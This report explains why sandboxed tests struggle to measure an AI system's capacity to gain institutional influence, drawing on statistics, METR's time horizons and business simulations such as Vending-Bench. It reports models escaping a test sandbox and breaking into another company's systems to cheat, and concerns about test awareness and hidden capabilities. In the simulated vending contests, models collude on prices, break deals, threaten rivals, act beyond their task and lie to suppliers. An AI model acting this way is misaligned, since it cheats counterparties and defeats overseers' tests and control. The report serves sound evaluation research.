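# Why sandboxed tests struggle to measure an AI's capacity to gain influence through institutions

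## What institutional influence is, and how AI capabilities are tested now

AI developers and government institutes test advanced AI systems to find out what harm the systems could do. Many of these tests run in a sandbox, a closed environment where the system's actions should have no effect on the outside world. In one such test, a language model manages a simulated shop. It orders stock, sets prices and answers customers, who are simulated users (each played by a second language model). At the end, a program counts the money. A good result shows that the model can keep a small business going in the simulation, but not whether it could build a firm that banks lend to, suppliers trust and officials agree to license.

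Building such a firm takes institutional influence, the power to shape what people and organisations do. This power comes from money, allies and legal standing rather than physical force. Companies, charities, trade unions and political parties all have some. An AI system might gain it for an owner who has given it a goal and a budget, or conceivably for its own ends. In either case, assessors would like to know in advance how much it could gain. This is hard to test in a sandbox because the people who grant influence are outside it.

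### Money, allies and legal standing

Money is the easiest part to observe, as a balance the holder can spend or a credit line it can draw on. Allies are people and organisations that will do things for the holder that they would not do for a stranger, such as a supplier who ships goods today and accepts payment in sixty days, or a former customer who recommends the firm to the city council. Legal standing is recognition by courts and public bodies, shown by an entry in a company register, a licence to handle food, or a signature that a judge will enforce. Whether an AI system could hold any of this in its own name is a question of legal personhood. Even if that question is unresolved, the system can act through delegated authority, which is the power to act that a person or company lends an AI agent, such as a payment card or the right to sign.

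*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) distinguishes five kinds of power: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. Economic power corresponds roughly to what this report calls money, and authoritative power to legal standing. Epistemic power (over what people know) and narrative power (over the stories through which they understand it) are mostly ways of winning allies. Physical power is outside the report's subject. The division into money, allies and legal standing is cruder, but it suits testing because an outsider can check each part, for example with a bank statement for money, a supplier's credit terms for allies and a register entry for legal standing.

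Each part of institutional influence can be used to gain others. For example, a new catering firm with a little cash can pay for registration and insurance. Registration lets it open a business account, and a year of orderly statements helps it get a loan for a second van. With two vans the firm can serve a hospital, and having the hospital as a client helps it get better terms from a wholesaler. By the third year, the local trade association has asked the owner to comment on new hygiene rules, and she knows the officials who write them.

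None of these steps needed exceptional skill. The firm rose through social feedback, in which an actor's earlier success changes how others treat it and so changes its later success. At each step the counterparty, meaning the person or organisation on the other side of a deal, request or relationship, looked at the firm's record from the earlier steps. A firm with the same owner and food that missed one payment in its first year might never have got the loan.

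### The vocabulary of testing

Assessors distinguish capability, what a system can do when it tries, from propensity, what it tends to do when left to choose. A model that could talk a wholesaler into generous credit has that capability even if it never asks for credit unprompted. Elicitation is the use of tools, prompts and budget to bring out a system's best performance. Weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless.

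The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, defines elicitation more broadly, covering tendencies and effects as well. Developers who sign the code must at least match the effort that a relevant misuser could make, and must give the model the kind of tools it will have in expected use. The second condition is hard to meet when testing for influence, because a working firm's tools include its bank account, contacts and reputation, and an assessor cannot supply a reputation.

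The closing balance of the simulated shop is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a quantity that nobody can measure directly. How good a proxy it is depends on its construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. The balance plausibly reflects arithmetic, stock control and steadiness over a long task. But a model could finish with a high balance even if no loan officer would believe it, and a model that can win over investors could finish with a low one because it forgets to reorder stock.

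Sandboxes do not always contain the models tested in them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce military systems or real crises and, after such failures of containment, should not try. Assessors who want realism therefore have to accept some exposure to the outside world. They do so in open-world evaluations, which give a model a long, realistic task, usually with live services or people, and are judged by reading a few runs closely.

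Another problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, the result gives little information about how it tends to behave elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibilities that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes and that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it thinks.

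### Could influence without weapons be dangerous?

CSIS describes dangerous capabilities in terms of ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the ladder consists of the resources the actor can use to reach it, such as expertise, money, infrastructure, personnel, authority and a distribution network. In this account, people mostly already have money and authority, and AI adds information, code, planning and speed. To gain institutional influence, an AI system would help supply the money and authority as well. Institutional influence also has no obvious gate, because a firm gains it gradually, whereas a weapon is finished at a definite point. Assessors would have to decide how much influence is enough to cause concern.

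In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar argues that we should worry about people using AI to gain power. She adds that misaligned AI systems, which have goals their makers did not intend, could exploit some of the same dynamics. She observes that large undertakings now need many people. Amazon takes 1.5 million to run, and a leader who depends on that many people has to persuade them that the work is good or at least acceptable. A workforce of AI systems would remove that need.

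From there she describes three processes that reinforce one another. Concentrated wealth makes political influence easier to get. Control of a leading company or a government makes it easier to gain more wealth and to steer what the public hears. A public that understands less of what is happening is less able to resist either. Governments could also lose a selfish reason to serve their citizens, since citizens who no longer work pay little tax. Some of her routes to concentrated power are military, but the economic ones require no weapons or laboratories, and many of the steps could be legal. The experts she consulted disagree about which process matters most. Her argument depends on a series of conditional claims, each fairly plausible, but there are no measurements of how often any of them holds.

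The contrary view is that this is ordinary commerce, since successful companies gather money, partners and licences every day. Each part of influence also depends on other people's continuing consent. A bank can close an account, a supplier can demand cash in advance, a regulator can withdraw a licence and a court can set aside a contract, whereas nobody can recall a released pathogen. Influence gained in the open also attracts rivals and auditors, who watch for any actor doing suspiciously well.

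Hadshar herself gives reasons to support this side. No company today earns as much as 1% of world output, and mature democracies almost never suffer coups. If competition among AI developers stays strong, ordinary consumers will also have capable systems, which could even out differences between people. Nearly everyone has an interest in preventing extreme concentration of power, including most people who are powerful now, since they might lose to a rival. CSIS adds that AI can produce propaganda in bulk, but political influence still requires an audience and access to the platforms that audience uses. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would go further than either by treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They still propose a familiar constitutional remedy, checks and balances among the actors, but consider present rules too reactive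 to provide them.

Both sides agree that influence compounds and that institutions can take it away. They disagree about which happens faster, and about whether banks, regulators and voters stay independent of the actor they are supposed to correct. For a single firm in a competitive market, institutions can probably remove influence faster than it compounds. This is less certain if one model acts for hundreds of firms at once, because a bank that closes one suspicious account learns nothing about the others. Settling the disagreement requires measuring both rates, and a test that records only the shop's closing balance doesn't measure either.

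### What developers have to test

The European code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The chairs who led the drafting assumed there would be between five and fifteen. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the chapter requires these companies always to assess four risks: loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They must also look for other risks.

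The code therefore explicitly covers manipulation, which it defines as strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. The definition applies to manipulation aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and it specifically mentions exchanges over many turns. The code also lists autonomous operation and long-horizon planning among the capabilities that can create systemic risk, and "power-seeking" among the propensities that can do so. Neither list has a separate entry for acquiring money or other resources, though both are open-ended.

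A developer could still count institutional influence as a systemic risk under the code. Concentration of power is one of the example risks that developers must draw on when they compile their own list, and the characteristics that help identify a systemic risk (it grows with the model's reach, sets off chain reactions and is hard to reverse) fit accumulated influence fairly well. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the developer must then write scenarios of how each risk on its list could arise in real-world settings.

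A scenario describes how influence might build up but does not measure it. The code's lists of risks and its rules for rigorous evaluation contain no measure of how much influence a model has gathered or could gather. The closest thing that can be counted is the number of people and businesses that use the model, but this is a poor proxy, since a spreadsheet program can have many users without bargaining with any of them. Evaluations must also have external validity, which in research usually means that the result holds outside the test. Achieving this is the main difficulty in testing for influence in a sandbox.

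OpenAI's counterpart is its Preparedness Framework, a process for tracking capabilities that could bring new risks of severe harm. The company first published it in December 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting it, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported, so any list of its categories may soon be out of date. OpenAI's announcement that month, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, opened with two computer security developments, the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might reach the framework's Critical level for cyber capability.

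OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI says that Astra, when suitably equipped, can find previously unknown security holes in a wide range of strongly defended targets and work out how to attack them, without a human directing each step. A sandbox suits this sort of threshold because a tester can copy a program, and the program's flaws exist whether or not anyone trusts the attacker. A sandbox is less suited to testing whether an AI could get credit from a wholesaler, because that credit exists only if the wholesaler decides to give it.

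OpenAI also plans for risks outside the sandbox. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes sandboxes for the research stage, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after release.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) has four thresholds at which the company recommends stronger precautions. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns the automation of research and development. None is a threshold for persuasion, resource acquisition or influence accumulated over time. Evidence that a system lacks the propensity to deceive or manipulate users can, however, form part of the case that it will not commit sabotage. The policy is deliberately narrow, and Anthropic handles other concerns through its usage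 rules and its research on societal impacts.

The threshold for misaligned systems comes closest to institutional influence. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Anthropic expects it to matter first inside AI companies and later, possibly, in government. A bank or a ministry grants this kind of reliance and access to an organisation it has come to trust. Under the policy, the developer takes both as given and assesses the sabotage that could follow. A test of institutional influence would have to begin earlier, when the bank or ministry could still refuse to grant them.

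## Measurement theory: what is lost without real people and long periods

A sandbox lacks a bank that is free to refuse a loan, social feedback, and the years it takes for a firm's gains to build on one another. More test runs would reduce some of the resulting errors but not others.

### Counterparties who choose, learn and retaliate

Most coding tests have a fixed answer, so a program that passes on Monday will pass on Friday, no matter how many other people have submitted the same one. The outcome of a request for credit is less fixed, because the wholesaler who receives it can compare it with other requests, remember the last customer who wrote in similar terms, and call a competitor to ask about the sender.

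Suppose an AI agent writes an excellent letter asking for sixty days' credit and sends it to 500 wholesalers. In the first week, one in ten agrees. By the third week, several have noticed that the letters are identical, their trade association has circulated a warning, and nobody agrees any more. A sandbox that supplies a fresh simulated wholesaler for every letter would show a 10% success rate for as long as it ran. Such a sandbox can also understate the agent's success. A real wholesaler who has received six payments on time may offer better terms without being asked, but a fresh simulated one has no reason to.

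Retaliation often comes after a short test has finished. Suppose an agent gains £100 a month from trading with a supplier, and the supplier will never deal with the agent again if it refuses to pay a £500 bill. An agent that refuses to pay is £400 ahead after one month and £3,100 behind after 36, even if the supplier never sues. A one-month test would therefore wrongly rank refusing above paying, and repeating the test a thousand times would only make assessors more confident in that ranking. Statisticians call this error bias, and unlike noise, it does not average out over repeated runs.

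METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has acknowledged similar gaps in its own tests of long tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences between those tasks and real ones. None of the tasks involves dealing with other autonomous agents, few require economical use of a limited resource, and very few penalize errors heavily. METR says other agents would probably make the tasks harder. In a test of influence, those agents' decisions are also what the assessor wants to measure.

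Some counterparties will be AI agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, expect companies' agents to deal increasingly with agents from other organisations, both known and unknown. This could help assessors a little, because if an AI agent runs the wholesaler's credit desk, they could in principle put a copy of it in the sandbox. The copy would be a better stand-in than a simulated user, whose likeness to a real wholesaler is uncertain. But the company behind the real agent can rewrite its instructions after a bad debt, warn other companies or go to court. The copy would reproduce almost none of these later reactions, even if it reproduced the wholesaler's first decision quite well.

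### Gains that compound

Suppose, to illustrate the effect of time, that two AI systems each run a small business with the same starting stake. One increases its stake by 3% a month on average and the other by 6%. After one month the difference is hardly visible, but after 36 months the first has multiplied its stake by 2.9 and the second by 8.1.

Luck also affects the monthly results. Assume that returns have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so that a month of −7% or +13% would be unremarkable for the slower business. Assume too that the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the result of another. The usual formula for comparing two averages then gives the number of runs an assessor needs in each group:

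n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² ÷ 3² ≈ 174

The 10 is the standard deviation and the 3 is the difference between the two growth rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Longer trials need fewer runs because good and bad months partly cancel out.

| Length of each trial | Stake multiplied by, at 3% a month | Stake multiplied by, at 6% a month | Runs needed per group |
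|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.03 | 1.06 | 174 |
| 6 months | 1.19 | 1.42 | 29 |
| 12 months | 1.43 | 2.01 | 15 |
| 36 months | 2.9 | 8.1 | 5 |

(An exact calculation for small groups would add a run or so to the last figure.)

In every row, the assessor needs about 174 months of trading per group. An AI developer can collect these in one month by running 174 copies of a model at once, which is impossible with a human manager. But many short runs can replace a few long ones only if later months resemble the first. A new firm may grow slowly while it is unknown, faster once it has references, and slowly again when rivals notice it. In that case, 174 first months would give a precise estimate of first-month results but wouldn't show how the firm performs later.

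An assessor who runs each system only once learns very little. If monthly returns follow a bell curve, the slower business beats the faster one in about 42% of one-month comparisons. Even after three years of compounding, it would finish ahead about one time in ten.

The assumption that runs are independent is also doubtful once real people are involved. Suppose an assessor tests one system in Leeds and the other in Bristol. Businesses in the same city deal with the same banks and go through the same bad summer, so the results of any two runs there might have a correlation of 0.05. At that correlation, 174 runs in one city would estimate the average about as precisely as 18 independent runs. The assessor could run both systems in both cities so that local conditions largely cancel out in the comparison, but the runs would then compete for the same customers, and a good month for one would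 cause a bad month for another.

Errors, like gains, compound over long periods. Reid and colleagues cite long-horizon planning as an area where AI agents struggle, because early mistakes affect every later step and there is no known best plan to compare with. A system with a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake each month has a 70% chance of surviving 36 months, while one with a 5% monthly chance has a 16% chance. In a one-month test, their survival rates would be 99% and 95%, and many assessors would call both reliable.

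### Rare successes

For someone worried about concentrated power, exceptional outcomes may matter more than the average. Suppose that 99 runs in 100 leave the stake unchanged and one multiplies it by 500. The average multiple is then about six, but an assessor would see no growth in almost every run.

If the runs are independent and each has a 1% chance of producing the exceptional outcome, five runs will miss it 95% of the time (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95). An assessor needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Five runs without an exceptional outcome rule out only rates above 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

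If a model succeeds in one run out of 100, five test runs will almost certainly include no successes. After release, customers may run the model thousands of times. A thousand independent runs would produce about ten successes, so at least one is almost certain. The actual number would probably be lower than ten, since a town with room for one dominant caterer doesn't have room for ten, but even one success would matter.

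Assessors rarely have the budget for 299 long runs, and live trials tend to have only a handful. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the UK AI Security Institute, lists low statistical power among the main problems of long evaluations, because each repetition takes so much time and money. In one run it examines, an AI agent and the 79 helpers it deployed generated about 13 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, while writing a machine-learning paper. At that rate, 299 runs would leave nearly four billion tokens to read. The software the paper describes, also called Transect, helps reviewers navigate such records. Pilditch and colleagues are clear that better reading does not make up for too few runs, but it may still show an assessor that a failed run came close to succeeding, which the final score would hide.

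In principle, testers could estimate the chance of a rare success in less time by measuring each step separately. A success with a 1% chance might consist of five steps, each with a chance of about 40% once the previous step has succeeded. Thirty attempts at each step would take no longer than thirty complete runs, and multiplying the five success rates would give a rough estimate of the overall chance.

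This works well when an assessor can set up the starting position for each step, as with a half-finished program. In a test of influence, the fourth step might begin with two years of good relations with a bank. An assessor could buy a firm that has such relations and hand it to the agent, but this would test only whether the agent can use a reputation that other people built. Testing whether the agent could have built such a reputation itself is probably harder.

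### Success that depends on earlier success

The calculations so far treat success as arriving at a steady rate, but social feedback makes it depend on what happened earlier. In a simple model from probability theory, two equally good caterers start with one customer each. Every new customer picks an existing customer at random and goes to the same caterer. As the town grows, each caterer's share of the market settles at a level that is equally likely to be anywhere between almost nothing and almost everything. A visitor to one such town would see a stable market leader and probably credit it with better food.

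Real markets run only once, so observers usually can't tell how much of a market leader's success was luck of this kind. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem by running the same market several times in parallel. Their study, often called the Music Lab experiment, had 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers. They could listen to 48 unknown songs, rate them and download the ones they liked.

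Salganik and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to an independent group, which saw only the names of the songs and bands. They divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where participants could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All songs began with no downloads. A song's share of downloads in the independent group served as a measure of its quality, since nobody there knew what others had chosen. The differences among the eight worlds showed how much a song's success could vary when its quality stayed the same.

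In the first of two experiments, the songs appeared in random positions in a grid, with the download counts beside them. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most popular song at the top, which made other people's choices more noticeable. In both experiments, downloads were spread more unequally across songs in all eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's market share also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

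A sandbox test that gives a model a fresh simulated user for each conversation resembles the independent group. It might measure persuasive skill quite accurately. But if influence behaves like music downloads, even a perfect measure of skill would predict a model's eventual influence only loosely. It could probably separate very weak models from very strong ones, but it would be little use for comparing the many in between. Assessors would instead have to estimate a range of possible outcomes and their probabilities, which would require several parallel markets, each with its own people. Salganik and colleagues needed over 14,000 participants to get reasonably steady results from theirs, even though those participants were only deciding whether to download a free song.

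A loan officer has a professional duty to check the borrower and will face questions if the loan goes bad, so she might pay less attention to popularity than a teenager choosing music. But banks deliberately use credit histories, which are formal records of how others have fared with the borrower. Salganik and colleagues also expected social influence to be stronger in real cultural markets, where advertising and media attention play a part, than in their experiment. The experiment is good evidence that feedback can make success unpredictable, but we can't infer much from it about how unpredictable a firm's access to credit would be.

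*Leading the Herd Astray* reports a related experiment on whether false popularity can become real. The experimenters inverted the popularity ranking of songs and let 12,207 participants carry on from there. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but this self-fulfilling effect did not hold for the market as a whole. The result matters for AI tests because an agent could create its own false popularity, which the experimenters had to do for the songs, by writing fake reviews or inventing early customers. A sandbox might show that an agent can write fake reviews, but how much they would help it depends on how many people follow the crowd and how many check.

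AI systems also differ from songs and human entrepreneurs in other ways that affect prediction. Assessors can start identical copies of a model from the same point, which removes a large source of uncertainty in studies of people, whose careers cannot be rerun. But assessors cannot reset the people the model deals with. A banker who has met the first copy will treat the second differently. Copies can also share a reputation. If one copy cheats a bank, the bank may refuse all of them, and if one performs well, thousands of others may benefit from a record they did not help make. In Music Lab, by contrast, the worlds could be compared because they could not affect one another.

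An agent can write a year's worth of business letters in an afternoon, but a hospital that wants to see a year of accounts must still wait a year. When the counterparty is slow, a faster agent gains influence only by approaching more counterparties at once. Unlike a song in Music Lab, an agent can also try another line of business if the first fails to attract customers. This should make its final success less dependent on early luck, though Music Lab's results don't show how much less.

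### How long a task can assessors measure?

The best-known attempt to measure performance on long tasks is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR pays experienced specialists to attempt each task and averages the successful times. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task, fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the point where the curve crosses 50%. The agent is usually several times faster than the humans, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works for two hours.

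METR's time-horizon method works only if models fail some of the tasks. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours (METR, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, 2025), and those driving the calculation mostly took eight hours or less (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026). Models soon reached the top of this range. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). In May, METR added a notice to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

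METR has since raised the ceiling by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks in its update of 20 November, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays coverage by MIT Technology Review. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warn in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a further report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about one working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The Newsroom America and Faisal accounts are second-hand, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

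The results were much weaker on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links the gap to training. Developers improve models by rewarding correct answers. This is easier in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer, than in work where success is vague or slow to appear. Building influence is work of this latter kind, since a firm may not learn for a year whether taking on a partner was wise.

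Statistical reanalyses suggest that the trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as one person typically differs from another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. He recommends diagnostic plots for checking construct validity,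 especially as test collections add longer tasks.

The horizons also may not apply to ordinary work, even within software. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents succeeded at 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Even the longer of these tasks are far short of a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on internal tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after an upward adjustment of his own. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Some of the gap may come from how each company estimates task length. METR itself warns that its tasks are much cleaner than real work, and notes that most jobs involve dealing with other people. Still, a gap this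 large in the field where AI is strongest is a good reason not to apply the horizons to banking or politics.

One could still extrapolate from one-week tasks to three-year tasks. Three years of full-time work is about 156 working weeks, or a little over seven doublings from one week. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach three-year tasks in about 26 months. This estimate might be roughly right for very large software projects.

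The calculation is less meaningful for institutional influence, because it is unclear what counts as one task. METR does not treat a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. A shop that places similar orders every morning for three years may be doing a one-day task about a thousand times, which present tests could measure reasonably well. A firm that spends three years winning a ministry's confidence is doing something closer to a single long task, since each meeting depends on the earlier ones. To measure how long that task takes humans, METR would have to pay people to run firms for three years, and much of the recorded time would be spent waiting for officials to decide.

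## Simulated businesses and simulated people

In a simulation, nobody has to wait for officials. When the model finishes its work for the day, the program skips to the next morning, so a simulated year of trading takes only as long as the model's decisions. Assessors can also rerun the year from the same starting point, which they could not do with a real business. But they have to invent everyone the model deals with.

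### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500, a vending machine in San Francisco and one simulated year to make money. Andon Labs also tests AI agents in real businesses, and it made this simulation messier after seeing what went wrong with its real vending machines. According to a slide from a company talk, reproduced in AI Engineer (2026), a run lasts 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other tests on the slide.

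The model plays Charles Paxton, an agent employed by an invented company called Vendings and Stuff, which offers no help. It has to search the internet for wholesalers, negotiate with them by e-mail and order goods. The goods arrive at a storage room, and the model has tools to move them into the vending machine, collect the cash, take notes and set reminders. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The site costs $2 a day, and if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row, it goes bankrupt and the run ends early.

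Some of the simulated suppliers quote absurd prices or advertise one deal and then offer a worse one. Deliveries come late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers write to demand refunds. Andon Labs scores a model by averaging its year-end bank balance over five runs, so unsold stock counts for nothing.

Scores have risen quickly. Andon Labs' straight-line fit through the record-setting models rises by $822 a month, or about $8,200 over the ten months to September 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, averaged $8,018. By late September, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 are much too close to rank, since Andon Labs gives a margin of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5 and $1,200 for Opus 4.7.

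According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year. Astra makes about a quarter of that. If the linear trend continued, the record would reach $63,000 in a little under five years, but Astra alone beat the previous record by more than $4,000, so the trend may be a poor guide.

Simulation is also cheap enough to allow the 299 runs that an assessor needs for a good chance of seeing a one-in-a-hundred success. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the cost of a simulated year at $810 with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428 over six runs. Simulating 299 years would therefore cost about $242,000 with Astra or $31,000 with GPT-6 Sol. No one could arrange that much trading with real wholesalers for either sum. However, the runs can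 reveal a rare success only if the simulation allows it, and a business with a single vending machine has little room for a spectacular one.

### Price agreements among rivals

In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can e-mail one another, trade and send money, but Andon Labs scores each model separately. In July 2026 it ran the Arena with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The business outlet Inc. Russia reports that the models knew their rivals were AI agents but saw only human pseudonyms. They could complain to a simulated management, which accepted complaints but never acted on them.

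Sol proposed the first price agreement, under which all three would profit by charging at least $2.15 a bottle for drinks that cost $1.50 wholesale. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus 5 cut its price to $2.14 too. Sol then asked management to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement.

Sol apparently took all of a rival's water sales by giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin. Real passers-by would probably be less sensitive to price, because many would use the nearer machine without comparing. If the simulated customers overreact to a one-cent difference, cheating on a price agreement is more profitable in the Arena than it would be on a real street.

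Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. It tried to divide the market by product type and agreed to minimum prices while planning to undercut them. It also went beyond its task of managing one machine by planning a second and selling goods wholesale to its rivals. It offered the rivals discounts if they kept to retail prices that suited it, and threatened a price war if they refused. In total, it broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.

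This is closer to institutional influence than anything in the solo test. A wholesaler that sets its customers' retail prices has power over what other firms do, and Opus 5 tried to get that power without being told to seek it. It is less clear whether the attempt made Opus 5 more money. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site that relays another outlet's report, Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5 the highest balance, $11,182, but that is its average from the solo test.

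The models' behavior changed within two months. In September Andon Labs ran four Arena games with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, and none of the three colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. All three still deceived their suppliers. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00. The supplier refused. Opus 5.5 then told a competing wholesaler that its current supplier charged $1.00, and the wholesaler matched that price.

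### What does the profit measure?

Andon Labs finds that the best models tend to keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and to get good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. A high balance is therefore decent evidence that a model can stay organised over a long task and can bargain with simulated suppliers. Both abilities are useful for building up a firm.

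The balance is a much weaker measure of influence. It records money, so allies count only if they save the model money before the year ends. It hardly reflects legal standing, because the model starts with an employer, a site and a bank account, and getting these might be the hardest part of the job in a real city.

The simulation also leaves out most of the ways dishonesty is caught or punished. A real wholesaler might ask to see the invoice for the $1.00 soda, or know the rival supplier well enough to call and check. Price-fixing among competitors is a crime in the United States, but the only authority in the Arena is a management that never acts. Suppose a price agreement adds $1,000 to a year's profit and carries a 5% chance of a $50,000 fine. On average it loses the firm $1,500, but a simulation without fines would record a gain of $1,000. Adding a simulated regulator would not fully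 solve the problem, because with a 5% chance of a fine in each run, a set of five runs would include no fines 77% of the time.

The fixed end date has a similar effect. A firm with no end date would have to keep paying its bills, but near the end of the simulated year a good reputation is worth almost nothing, and a cheated supplier may retaliate too late to affect the result. The model has access to the date and can take this into account.

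Another difficulty is that profit depends on both a model's capability and its propensities. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described that model as better aligned than its predecessors but worse at making money. The drop isn't necessarily a result of greater honesty. A post by the company's co-founder, which Backlist reproduces, points to the model's system card (the developer's own report on it), where weak resistance to adversarial agents helps to explain the drop. A model can lose money because it refuses to cheat or because others cheat it, and its balance alone doesn't show which happened. The top scores also don't suggest that models need to lie to do well. Andon Labs says that Astra, which has the highest score, never lied, while GPT-6 Sol, in second place, did.

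Models might also treat real suppliers differently. Inc. Russia writes that the researchers acknowledged that the models knew they were in a simulation, but Vending Times reports that co-founder Lukas Petersson said this was unclear. A model that thinks it is playing a game may see a false quote as a legitimate move, much as a poker player sees a bluff. Petersson replies that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models can. That seems a fair reason to take the lies seriously, but it doesn't make the profits a better guide to what the same model would earn from people who can stop trading with it.

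### Rivals that adapt and consequences that last

Some newer simulations have stronger built-in reactions. In *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a model manages a football club for 20 simulated years. It buys and sells players, negotiates contracts, invests in training facilities and picks the team. The game pauses for decisions between 340 and 400 times, and the model starts a fresh conversation at each pause. It can look up past events in an archive, but its only record of its plans is its own notebook.

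The other clubs respond to the model's actions. A rejected bid for a player raises the hidden price that his club will accept, repeated deals with one club raise its prices, and too many offers make it refuse to negotiate for a time. The board can sack the manager, and a club that runs out of money loses points and has to sell players. These consequences can last for years. For example, a run that settles early after ten of its twenty years keeps only about 28% of a positive score.

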